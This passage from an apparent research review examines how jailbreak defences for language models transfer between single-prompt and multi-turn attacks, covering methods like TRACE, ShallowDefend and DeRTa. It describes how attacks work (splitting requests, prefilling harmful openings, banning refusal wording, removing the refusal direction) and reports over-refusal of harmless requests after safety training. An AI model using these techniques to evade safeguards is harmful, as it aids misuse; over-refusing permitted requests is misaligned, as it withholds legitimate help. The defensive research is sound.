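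The choice of judge adds further doubt, because Qwen3Guard, the classifier that supplied the rewards during training, also scored both sets of ablations. On WildJailbreak, DACE and MAGIC had ASRs of 6.8% and 19.8% when scored by Qwen3Guard, 25.7% and 26.2% when scored by GPT-4o, and 25.7% and 46.7% when scored by WildGuard, another classifier. The 13-point gap that Yu and colleagues divided among DACE's parts therefore shrinks to half a point or grows to 21 points, depending on whether the independent judge is GPT-4o or WildGuard.

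In small-scale trials on Qwen3.6-27B, Zheng and colleagues compared attack sources using equal amounts of training data. They tested the trained models with H-CoT, an attack on a model's written reasoning. It succeeded on 16% of 50 requests after training on JailbreakSkill's attacks and on 30% after training on MAGIC's, a difference of seven requests that could be chance. When they expanded the JailbreakSkill training set from 1,022 to 4,092 examples, H-CoT's success rate rose to 26%, although the mix of data and the length of training also changed. Adding a stage of reinforcement learning with JailbreakSkill's attacks lowered the rate to 4%.

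## Does single-prompt training carry over to conversations?

DACE trained models only on single prompts and cut X-Teaming's success on Qwen2.5-7B by just 17%, so such training may carry over poorly to conversations. But X-Teaming makes ten attempts per goal, which may hide some of the improvement. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how much of an attack's success comes from the conversation itself and how much from repeated attempts.

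### What a conversation changes

In a conversation, an attacker can spread a request over several messages, none of which needs to look harmful. At turn t, the target responds to the whole history

hₜ = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₜ)

where each u is a message from the user and each a is one of the target's replies. Training on single prompts covers only histories with one message.

*TRACE* (Li, Li et al., 2026) proves that a low loss on single prompts doesn't by itself guarantee anything about conversations. Two models can have the same training loss even if one never gives a harmful reply in a conversation and the other gives one at every turn. Risk also accumulates over turns, as it does over repeated attempts with single prompts. If a model that has been safe so far has at least a 5% chance of giving a harmful reply at each turn, the chance of at least one harmful reply in eight turns is at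 least about 34%. A longer conversation can therefore help an attacker even if earlier turns have no effect on the target. The proof only rules out a guarantee, so single-prompt training may still carry over in practice.

### The same request in one message or several

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) changed the form of a request while keeping its meaning constant. They took 4,136 harmful instructions that asked for the answer in a cipher, Welsh or Tamil, and sent each one either as a single message or split across several. Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the single message succeeded 21.0% of the time and the split version 24.1%. They counted any reply with a harmfulness score above zero as a success, a lenient standard.

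The averages are close, but individual models differed much more. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when divided and 8.3% worked only as a single message. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), an earlier paper on the same comparison, found the opposite pattern on GPT-3.5. Every divided attack that worked also worked as a single message, but a third of the successful single messages failed when divided.

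The language of the answer mattered too. Across five of the models, the divided version did better than the single message in only four of 15 combinations of model and output format. It did worse on all five when the answer had to be in Welsh, succeeding 4% of the time on GPT-4 compared with 58% for the single message. A score of zero can mean that the model failed to decode the request, so decoding failures may explain some of these differences.

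These results give little reason to think that models are generally weaker when a request is divided across messages, but they do show that a model can refuse a request in one form and comply with it in the other. Because the messages were fixed in advance, the experiment did not test attacks such as Crescendo, which build on the target's replies.

### Do conversations just allow more attempts?

Some studies that report a large advantage for conversations also give them more attempts. In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time within five turns but only 35% of the time in one. Five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time, although that figure would be lower if some goals were harder than others. Li and colleagues summarise *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) as finding that varying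 a single-prompt attack can recover much of the advantage.

Few studies match the budgets of single-prompt and multi-turn attacks, and their results conflict. *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which trains one AI agent to attack another, found peak success rates of 73.1% with a single message and 77.4% with up to three, though the single message had a larger token budget. Panfilov and colleagues tested PAIR and Crescendo with nearly equal budgets, and PAIR did better overall but not on the more robust targets. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt of each kind and found that conversations succeeded more often than single prompts with the same goals, and that the gap grew with the number of turns. But it grouped the conversations by how many turns they had needed to succeed, which suggests that they had already worked in an earlier search. That would give them an advantage over newly generated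 single prompts.

*MT-JailBench* provides indirect evidence by comparing the components of conversational attacks. It separates prompt generation (writing the next message) from refinement (rewriting a failed message) and flow control (deciding whether to continue, retry, restart or stop). Starting from the Crescendo attack, the researchers replaced one component at a time with its counterpart from another attack, keeping the budget and judge fixed. Prompt generation made the most difference, and refinement and flow control had moderate effects. The two attacks with the strongest prompt generators, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message after reading the target's last reply.

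If repetition were the main source of success, we would expect refinement and flow control to matter most, because they determine how an attack uses extra attempts. The benchmark's limit of ten interactions also changed Crescendo's ASR by at most about five percentage points on any of four models. X-Teaming's ASR fell by 16 to 31 points, so its usual results do depend heavily on repetition. But *MT-JailBench* compares conversational attacks only with one another, so it can't show how well a single-prompt search would do with ten queries.

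Wei, Lee and Erichson (*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, 2026) tested how much of the conversation a successful attack needs. They removed the earliest user messages, sent the rest unchanged in a new chat and let the target model write new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that achieves about the same score as the full conversation. They divided this by the original number of messages. The resulting ratio is 1 if the attack needs every message.

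For two-message attacks, the average ratio was 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail, which uses a trained attacker model. A single two-message attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so the last message was enough by itself in about 54% of the X-Teaming attacks and 64% of the TROJail attacks. For 111 successful five-message X-Teaming attacks, the average ratio was 0.51, or about two and a half messages. These ratios may be too low, because each shortened version is a new attempt that may succeed by luck, and the shortest one that works sets the ratio.

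Many two-message attacks are therefore single-prompt attacks that attackers needed a conversation to find, and training on single prompts could in principle block them. Longer attacks usually need some of the history. Wei and colleagues also point out that the attacker may have needed the removed messages to discover the later ones. So repetition explains part of the advantage of conversations, but probably not all of it. Russinovich and colleagues' experiment on Llama-2 70B also supports this conclusion, because compliance with the same message depended heavily on the history.

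### Learning from single requests

TRACE, short for Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure, directly tests whether single-prompt training carries over to conversations. Li and colleagues trained five open models on 400 examples. Each example had a harmful request, a safe answer and a rejected answer, and none contained a conversation. They then ran seven multi-turn attacks against the trained models.

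Their method changes how much the model learns from each token. For the safe answer, it compares the original model with a copy from which researchers have removed the internal direction associated with refusal. The score of token j is

rⱼ = log p(token j | original model) − log p(token j | copy without refusal)

A high score means that the token is much more likely when the model can refuse. TRACE then adds a share of the later scores to each token's own:

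Gⱼ = rⱼ + λGⱼ₊₁

If an answer has two tokens with scores of 2 and 3, and λ is 0.5, the second token keeps its score of 3, but the first rises to 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. Training then weights the usual loss on the safe answer by adjusted versions of these values, which gives the first token more weight because it leads to a refusal.

In the rejected answer, TRACE selects up to ten positions where the current model makes the rejected token unusually likely compared with the original model. At each position, it trains against that token and several likely alternatives, so that the model doesn't express the same harmful content in other words. A third term penalises large gradients, which limits how far training moves the model from its original behaviour.

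Li and colleagues also derive a condition under which this training would reduce risk in conversations:

risk ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

Risk here is the expected number of harmful replies. B measures the original model's tendency to produce harmful tokens in the conversations that the trained model encounters. ρ is the share of B that comes from contexts matching the intent of a training request, and Δ measures how strongly training suppressed harmful tokens on those requests. ε allows for differences between the request and the conversation, and L is any increase in risk in contexts that training didn't cover.

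With ρ = 0.8, Δ = 2, ε = 0.5 and L = 0, the bound is about 49% of B. If ε rises to 1, the bound equals B, so a reduction is no longer guaranteed. Protection therefore carries over only if the model treats a conversation much like a single request with the same intent. The bound doesn't prove that the trained model is safer than the original, because the original model would have had different conversations.

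The table gives Li and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, with relative reductions in brackets. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method for training on pairs of better and worse answers, used the same 400 examples. MHJ is a set of human-written conversations.

| Attack | Before | After DPO | After TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 91.8% | 92.5% (−0.01) | 34.0% (0.63) |
| ActorAttack | 58.2% | 54.8% (0.06) | 22.1% (0.62) |
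| RACE | 40.4% | 35.6% (0.12) | 18.9% (0.53) |
| Crescendo | 56.0% | 64.7% (−0.15) | 31.3% (0.44) |
| STAR | 61.3% | 60.7% (0.01) | 43.3% (0.29) |
| MHJ, fixed messages | 68.0% | 62.0% (0.09) | 22.8% (0.67) |
| SafeDialBench, fixed messages | 43.4% | 42.2% (0.03) | 17.6% (0.59) |
| GCG, single prompt | 18.6% | 15.4% (0.17) | 3.3% (0.82) |

DPO gave almost no protection against conversational attacks, but it gave little against GCG either, so it had little to carry over. Much of TRACE's protection did carry over. It reduced the average ASR of the seven conversational attacks from 59.9% to 27.1%, a relative reduction of 0.55, compared with 0.82 for GCG. Some of that gap may come from adaptation rather than from the conversational format, because the GCG prompts were fixed in advance while five of the conversational attacks adapted to the trained model. TRACE's average relative reduction was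 0.63 against the two conversational attacks with fixed messages and 0.50 against the five that adapted.

Li and colleagues chose TRACE's settings on Llama, so these results may overstate its benefit. With 20 positions instead of ten, for example, the average ASR was 46.6%. With similar settings on other models, the relative reduction was 0.57 on Gemma-3-1B and 0.52 on Qwen-3.5-9B, but only 0.27 on Qwen-3.6-27B. X-Teaming still succeeded 76.7% of the time on Qwen-3.5-9B. The results for a fifth model, Qwen-3.5-27B, are hard to use because its seven conversational ASRs before training are identical to Llama's to two decimal places, which is probably a copying error.

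Weighting the safe answer contributed most. Without it, TRACE's average attack success rate on Llama rose from 27.1% to 50.4%. Adding it to DPO lowered DPO's average from 58.9% to about 41%. The examples were the same each time, so whether single-prompt training carries over depends on the training method as well as the data.

### Single requests compared with conversations

None of these studies trains one model on single requests and another on conversations with the same goals. But two of them train the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, with some of the same methods. Li and colleagues trained it on single requests, and Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, trained it on conversations. Both tested on MHJ and reported scores from a HarmBench classifier.

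| Training method | Trained on single requests | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.0% → 70.4% (−0.04) | 51.0% → 33.3% (0.35) |
| DPO | 68.0% → 62.0% (0.09) | 51.0% → 40.4% (0.21) |
| X-Boundary | 68.0% → 65.5% (0.04) | 51.0% → 37.4% (0.27) |
| TRACE | 68.0% → 22.8% (0.67) | Not tested |
| ShallowDefend | Not tested | 51.0% → 27.0% (0.47) |

All three methods tested in both studies worked better when trained on conversations. Yet TRACE, trained on single requests, achieved the largest reduction. The two studies used different amounts of data and scored conversations differently, as the different starting rates show, so small differences between the columns mean little. Still, ordinary methods seem to need conversations in their training data more than TRACE does.

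*X-Teaming* (2025), which introduced the attack of the same name, examines transfer in the opposite direction, from conversations to single prompts. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general data mix, either alone or with one of two sets of safety conversations added. In this paper, WildGuard is a test that uses single adversarial prompts.

| Training data | X-Teaming ASR | WildGuard ASR |
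|---|---|---|
| General mix | 80.5% | 25.8% |
| Plus SafeMTData | 49.1% | 27.3% |
| Plus XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 23.7% |

Adding XGuard-Train's conversations to safety training cut the success of X-Teaming's conversational attacks by 72%, but the success of WildGuard's single-prompt attacks by only 8%. A developer who replaced single-prompt training with conversations could therefore leave the model vulnerable to single-prompt attacks.

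The two sets of conversations also protected against different attacks. The average attack success rate across X-Teaming and a second conversational attack was 20.8% with XGuard-Train and 29.0% with SafeMTData. If these are simple averages, the second attack succeeded about 19% of the time with XGuard-Train but about 9% with SafeMTData.

### Making the decision explicit

ShallowDefend starts from the observation that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A conversation can make a compliant opening seem natural, and the rest of the reply then follows from it. Ma and colleagues therefore train the model to begin each reply by assessing the user's intent and explicitly deciding whether to comply or refuse, before it writes its answer.

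Half of the training conversations come from five attack families, including Crescendo, and the other half are harmless chats. In the main version, the model earns a reward of 1 if its decision in the final turn matches the known type of conversation and it then writes an answer, and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't need a judge model.

The table shows the share of conversations that ended in a harmful reply before and after training. The AdvBench and HarmBench conversations pair new goals with the attack families used in training, while the other three sets come from elsewhere.

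| Test conversations | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 45.5% → 1.2% (0.97) | 50.8% → 2.9% (0.94) |
| HarmBench | 37.5% → 0.5% (0.99) | 47.5% → 2.4% (0.95) |
| MultiBreak | 40.2% → 3.4% (0.92) | 76.2% → 2.4% (0.97) |
| CoSafe | 15.1% → 1.6% (0.89) | 17.4% → 0.7% (0.96) |
| MHJ | 62.0% → 41.5% (0.33) | 77.7% → 24.8% (0.68) |

Protection carried over almost completely to MultiBreak and CoSafe but much less to the human-written conversations in MHJ, even though two of the five training families use tactics from the paper that introduced MHJ. GPT-5 mini scored these results, so the Llama figures for MHJ differ from those of the HarmBench classifier.

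The method seems to work because of the explicit decision. When Ma and colleagues left the decision out of training, safety fell on every test set, and on MHJ the model was less safe than the untrained one. When they forced an untrained model to begin with a decision to refuse, all its replies were safe.

Ma and colleagues replayed scripted user messages in every test, and they acknowledge that attackers who adapt remain an open problem. The model wrote new replies, but the next user message stayed the same even if it no longer fitted them. A message that relies on an earlier harmful detail may fail only because the trained model never supplied that detail. The near-perfect results on four of the test sets may therefore overstate protection against a new Crescendo search.

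A defence may not need to be trained on rewards that span the whole conversation. Wei and colleagues studied TurnGate, which decides at each turn whether to let a conversation continue. Training each decision only on the reward from its own turn worked nearly as well as including rewards from all later turns, once they had adjusted the decision threshold. TurnGate still reads the conversation so far, so this result doesn't suggest that a defence could judge each message separately.

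### A separate model that reads the conversation

*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes STREAM, a system that leaves the target model's weights unchanged. It uses a moderator model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 2,177 conversations that people had labelled turn by turn. When the moderator detects a harmful aim, it adds a warning to the user's message, and the target model then responds to the message with the warning included.

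| Target | Crescendo | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% → 18% (0.80) | 62% → 14% (0.77) | 100% → 90% (0.10) |
| o4-mini | 88% → 48% (0.45) | 66% → 30% (0.55) | 100% → 86% (0.14) |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano 8B | 82% → 48% (0.41) | 60% → 32% (0.47) | 100% → 92% (0.08) |

The training conversations included ActorAttack, but STREAM did about as well against Crescendo. Training was essential, since STREAM lowered GPT-4.1's average ASR from 83.3% to 40.7%, while the same small model without training lowered it only to 79.3%.

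STREAM appears to do very little against X-Teaming, but this could be largely because X-Teaming makes repeated attempts at each goal. If an attack with ten independent attempts succeeds on 99% of goals, each attempt has a 37% chance of success. If the attack's success rate (ASR) falls to 90%, the chance per attempt falls to 21%. That is a relative reduction of 44% per attempt, compared with only 9% in the ASR. A 44% reduction would be close to STREAM's results against the other two attacks on o4-mini and Llama. Kuo and colleagues don't report success per attempt, so this explanation remains a possibility.

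### The cost in refusals

Training on conversations can make a model refuse many more harmless requests. Lu, Liu and colleagues (*X-Boundary*, 2025) trained three models with SafeMTData, a dataset from the developers of ActorAttack. They compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with their own method, X-Boundary, which pushes the model's internal representations of harmful exchanges away from those of similar harmless ones. The table shows Crescendo's attack success rate (ASR) and the share of harmless requests the models refused in two test sets.

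| Model and training | Crescendo ASR | XSTest refused | PHTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 34.0% | 6.8% | 13.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.0% | 27.2% | 57.3% |
| X-Boundary | 10.0% | 8.4% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 62.0% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.0% | 46.0% | 53.7% |
| X-Boundary | 16.0% | 10.4% | 15.0% |
| Mistral 7B, before | 40.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
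| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.0% | 53.6% | 58.7% |
| X-Boundary | 14.0% | 19.2% | 26.3% |

After supervised fine-tuning, all three models refused more than half of PHTest's harmless requests. Lu and colleagues warn that a low attack success rate is unreliable when a model refuses this often, because it may be refusing indiscriminately. X-Boundary protected about as well against Crescendo with far fewer refusals, so most of the over-refusal wasn't needed for protection. On Llama 3 8B, X-Boundary protected about equally against two conversational attacks, with a relative reduction of 0.72 for ActorAttack and 0.71 for Crescendo.

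ShallowDefend also refused more harmless requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on XSTest and from 30.0% to 54.4% on XSB, a harder set of harmless requests. On Qwen3-8B, they rose from 7.2% to 26.4% on XSTest and from 15.6% to 56.8% on XSB. All four increases are too large to fall within the 95% confidence intervals.

Training on single requests also increased over-refusal. TRACE raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 5.5% to 17.2%, a slightly larger increase in percentage points than ShallowDefend's. But over-refusal can't explain most of TRACE's protection. With a different setting, TRACE refused 12.2% of the harmless requests and had an average conversational ASR of 31.3%. W-DOOR, another method trained on the same examples, refused almost as many (11.8%) but had an ASR of 59.3%.

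XSTest contains only single requests, so it can miss refusals that depend on earlier turns in a conversation. A model that has learned to suspect gradual escalation might answer a medical or legal question in a new chat but refuse it as the sixth question on the same subject. Measuring this would require harmless conversations that escalate the way Crescendo attacks do.

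## Why would protection transfer unevenly?

Training on GCG prompts gave R2D2 almost no protection against TAP, while training on PAP's persuasive rewrites protected Llama 3 8B against TAP but not against GCG. Five explanations could account for such differences. Safety training may cover too few kinds of input, other training objectives may outweigh refusal, refusal may depend on the first few words of a reply, attacks may exploit different features inside the model, or an adaptive search may find whatever weakness remains. Several could be true at once, but they make different predictions.

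### Too little coverage

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, describe a problem they call mismatched generalisation. A model picks up many abilities from pretraining, which uses far more varied text than safety training does. The model may therefore follow a harmful request if it understands the form of the request but safety training never covered that form.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" reports tests on 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. When the requests were put into a standard text encoding and the models were asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 complied with 34% and Claude v1.3 with 38%, compared with 3% and 0% of the plain requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it couldn't make sense of them. Greater ability therefore created a new weakness, but it didn't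 make models more vulnerable to every attack. One role-play attack succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of requests to GPT-4.

If coverage is the problem, protection should fade as attacks get further from the training examples. In a seminar talk, *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, Wang (2026) describes a way to measure this. Wang fine-tunes three open models on 47 jailbreak prompts from a dataset of more than 80,000, then tests them on 2,999 others at varied distances from the 47. If refusal improved as much for distant prompts as for close ones, that would count against the coverage explanation.

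Unless distance is defined in advance, anyone can explain a failure of transfer by calling the new attack distant. Wang avoids this by measuring distance in the model's own embeddings. But two prompts that look different to a person may be close in the embeddings, so this test can't fully distinguish the coverage explanation from one based on the model's internal features.

Several earlier results fit the coverage explanation. For example, training Sangfor's filter on classical Chinese barely helped it against requests disguised as mathematics. The comparison between TRACE and DPO fits less well. Both methods trained on the same single requests, but only TRACE gave much protection in conversations, so distance from the training examples can't explain the difference.

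### Competing objectives

A model can recognise a harmful request and still comply, because developers also train it to follow instructions and to continue text plausibly. Wei and colleagues point to the training objective of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. In simplified form, it is

objective = reward − β × change from the original model + γ × fit to pretraining text

where the reward reflects people's preferences between answers, and β and γ set the weights of the other two terms. Safety can affect only the reward, so training always trades it off against the rest. A jailbreak can exploit this by making refusal costly in some other way, for example by making it break an instruction that looks harmless.

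To test the idea, Wei and colleagues compared two attacks with altered versions that should create no conflict. The first attack tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the harmful requests (seven), compared with 6% (two) when the phrase was a neutral greeting. This difference could be due to chance. The second attack sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. GPT-4 complied with 25% of the requests (eight) under these rules and with none when they were reversed, a difference much less likely to be due to chance.

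On this account, training should protect against an attack only if it changes which of the competing objectives the model follows. Claude v1.3 seems to have learned to reject a role-play format without giving refusal a higher priority in general. The role-play attack that succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 never succeeded on Claude, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same format, and an attack that combined conflicting instructions with encoding succeeded on 84% of the harmful requests.

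Conversations add another conflict, because a refusal may not fit with what the model has already written. In Russinovich and colleagues' experiment on Llama-2 70B, the earlier exchanges made compliance almost certain, but this was no longer true when the researchers reworded the final message to name the request outright. The pull towards consistency can't have been overwhelming, since a plainer sign of harm overcame it.

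### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁)

where h₁ is the first token of the answer. Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. If the second factor stays close to 1, any attack that changes the first token will usually get the rest of the answer.

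Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal gives training few chances to penalise what would follow a harmful opening.

Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of these requests. That rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% when the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal. When they instead supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model gave harmful content 42.1% of the time. The two models' token predictions also differed much more over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep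 Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, describes the same pattern.

If shallow refusal is the main weakness, teaching a model to refuse later in its reply should protect it against many attacks at once. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests with the loss

loss = −α × log p(refusal | x, first k tokens of h) − (1 − α) × log p(answer | ordinary prompt)

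Training used an α of 0.2. Half the time k was 0, as in ordinary refusal training. Otherwise k was a random number from 1 to 100, so the model had to recover from a harmful opening.

| Attack | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% | 0.93 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% | 0.92 |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% | 0.79 |
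| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% | 0.50 |

Protection improved against all of these attacks, but least against GCG, even though GCG directly optimises for a compliant opening. On a second set of requests, the relative reduction for GCG was higher, at 0.71.

Qi and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include PAIR or TAP, but Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, later tested the idea against PAIR. They first confirmed that refusals come early. Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 480 of 800 attack prompts, and in 478 of those cases the refusal began within the first five tokens. They then trained Llama 3 70B in three ways: with ordinary refusals, with recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues, and with their own method, DeRTa. DeRTa also uses recovery examples, but adds the term

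−Σₜ log p("sorry" | x, first t − 1 tokens of h)

which trains the model to break off at every position in the harmful answer. In the table, CompletingAttack removes the formatting that marks a message as part of a chat, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. Relative reductions compared with ordinary refusal training are in brackets.

| Attack | Ordinary refusals | Recovery examples | DeRTa |
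|---|---|---|---|
| CompletingAttack | 95% | 25% (0.74) | 4% (0.96) |
| AutoDAN | 74% | 36% (0.51) | 2% (0.97) |
| CodeAttack | 86% | 88% (−0.02) | 21.5% (0.75) |
| PAIR | 76% | 78% (−0.03) | 24% (0.68) |

Recovery examples helped against CompletingAttack and AutoDAN but did nothing against PAIR or CodeAttack. They probably fail against PAIR because it rewrites a request until it looks acceptable, so nothing triggers a recovery. Shallow refusal, as Qi and colleagues define it, therefore doesn't explain the weakness to PAIR. DeRTa did protect against PAIR, which might mean that the model needs to be able to refuse at any point in a response. But DeRTa also trains on far more refusals per example, so its advantage may come from the amount of refusal training rather than the depth of the refusals.

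Other studies suggest that depth isn't all that matters. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer and reads the model's activations there. The signal of harm becomes clearer as the answer gets longer, which is evidence that models can detect harm well into a reply but may fail to act on it. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) also includes a case in which a model opens with a refusal and then complies, so the opening doesn't always determine the outcome.

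An early decision can even be useful. Ma and colleagues measured how ShallowDefend's training changed the model's predictions at each token. The changes spread over the assessment of the user's intent, peaked near the decision to comply or refuse, and then faded. ShallowDefend still concentrates safety near the start of a reply, but in an explicit decision instead of a stock phrase. It protected well against most of the scripted conversations in its tests.

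### Different features inside the model

Two attacks could also defeat the same model through different internal mechanisms, so training that blocks one mechanism might not block the other. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) looked for such mechanisms with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. They applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts on each of five open models, a total that probably includes the 300 plain requests. Each probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the attempt would succeed, before the model had written anything.

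On attacks like those in their training data, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on every model and over 80% on three of them. Kirch and colleagues then left one of the ten most successful attacks out of training at a time. The table shows average accuracy in that test, with the range across three types of probe.

| Model | Average accuracy with one attack held out |
|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 74–79% |
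| Llama 3.2 3B | 55–64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55–62% |
| Gemma 7B | 47–61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41–51% |

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features. They also used the probes to change the models' activations. Shifting the activations towards those that one type of probe associated with successful jailbreaks raised average compliance with plain harmful requests from 21.0% to 41.0%, and shifting them the other way cut it to 4.8%. The features therefore affect behaviour, but this doesn't show that each attack relies on different ones.

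Low accuracy on a new attack is also weaker evidence than it seems. A probe with no relevant information should score about 50% on a balanced test, so a score of 41% may have another cause. Every probe learns a cut-off as well as a pattern, and if a new attack shifted all the scores in one direction, the probe could misclassify most attempts while still ranking them correctly. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes couldn't detect. Their probes transferred best on Ministral, which they describe as having no explicit safety training, so safety training may create some of the differences between attacks.

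Other work points to a single shared mechanism. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on harmful and harmless requests:

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Removing the part of each activation that lies along r stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), this held across 13 open chat models. Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes suppress r. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) argue that adversarial attacks all work by removing this "refusal feature". They therefore remove it during training, which takes less compute than using real attacks, and show that doing so approximates the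 worst possible perturbation.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that differences in jailbreak success between a model's operating states align with a refusal-related axis. This result is predictive and doesn't show that movement along the axis causes the differences.

The two sets of findings are compatible if different attacks weaken the refusal direction in different ways. A rewritten request might hide the harm, while a suffix might prevent the model from acting on harm it has recognized. Training on one attack could then protect unevenly because it addresses only one of these ways, while training against the weakening itself should protect more evenly. A large gap in protection between GCG and PAIR after training with the refusal feature removed would be evidence against this explanation.

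Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, offer evidence of shared weaknesses from a different direction. They tested 20 open models on 10,329 prompts, made from 33 attacks and 313 requests, and sampled ten replies to each. A prompt's strength was the average score of the ten replies, and its success was the highest. To compare two models, they linked each of 10,000 harmless prompts to the 100 that the model represented most similarly. Similarity was then

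similarity = links found in both models ÷ links found in either model

Angell and colleagues found that strong prompts transferred better between similar models, and that no highly similar pair had poor transfer. They then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts. After this training, jailbreaks developed on the imitator worked better on the original, although the imitator had seen none of the original's refusals. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, not merely gaps in safety training.

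This is evidence that coverage is not a complete explanation. It is weaker evidence about the disagreement over internal features, because it concerns prompts transferring between models. Two similar models could share 33 different flaws, one for each attack, and the prompts would still transfer.

Protection could also be narrow because only a small part of a model's internal machinery controls refusal. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated R2D2 training on Mistral 7B and tracked the directions that control refusal. The effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions matter, stayed near 1.24 throughout, so R2D2 didn't build several separate routes to refusal. Greater rotation of those directions doesn't explain R2D2's protection either, because ordinary fine-tuning rotated them more (53° compared with 43°) and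 left the model less robust. Removing three directions at one layer of the final R2D2 model affected both protection and over-refusal, as old GCG prompts stopped working entirely and refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 23% to 97%.

### Pressure from the search

A search that can keep trying until it finds a gap doesn't need a particular style of attack. On this view, its budget and ability to adapt matter more than how closely its attacks resemble the training examples. Lan and colleagues' R2D2 run is a good test of this, because they both replayed old GCG prompts and generated new ones against the same versions of the model.

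| Training step | Old GCG prompts | New GCG prompts | New AutoDAN prompts | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 27.0% | 22.8% |

At step 250, a replay would have suggested almost complete protection, but a new search succeeded on 41.5% of the goals. Training used GCG attacks, so unfamiliarity with their general style can't explain this. Limited coverage could still contribute if the new suffixes were unlike those in the training pool. The perfect result at step 50 isn't a counterexample, because the model at that step refused every harmless XSTest request and gave no useful answer to any of 60 ordinary prompts.

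New GCG attacks also succeeded more often than AutoDAN, which R2D2 had never trained on. Lan and colleagues didn't run new attacks on the comparison model, so this alone doesn't show that the model gained less protection against GCG. Their result also differs greatly from the one in HarmBench, where GCG never succeeded on R2D2 with standard requests. They updated only a small set of added weights and used one model and one seed, so the details of the training may explain the difference.

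Search pressure doesn't fully explain the uneven protection, because some attacks that don't adapt to the target still succeed against a trained model. For example, TAP prompts developed on GPT-4 still usually worked on the original R2D2 model. If search pressure were the whole explanation, the strongest search should also stay strongest whatever the training, but training on GCG and training on PAP prompts had opposite results. Differences in search budget can change the size of the gaps between attacks, as in the null model, but can't easily reverse them.

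Wei and colleagues' results also illustrate the limits of this idea. The best single attack of 28 succeeded on 84% of 32 requests to Claude v1.3. Choosing the best attack for each request raised that to all 32, a gain of only five requests.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how protection should compare across three pairs of attacks if each explanation were the main one. "Even" means similar protection against both attacks in a pair.

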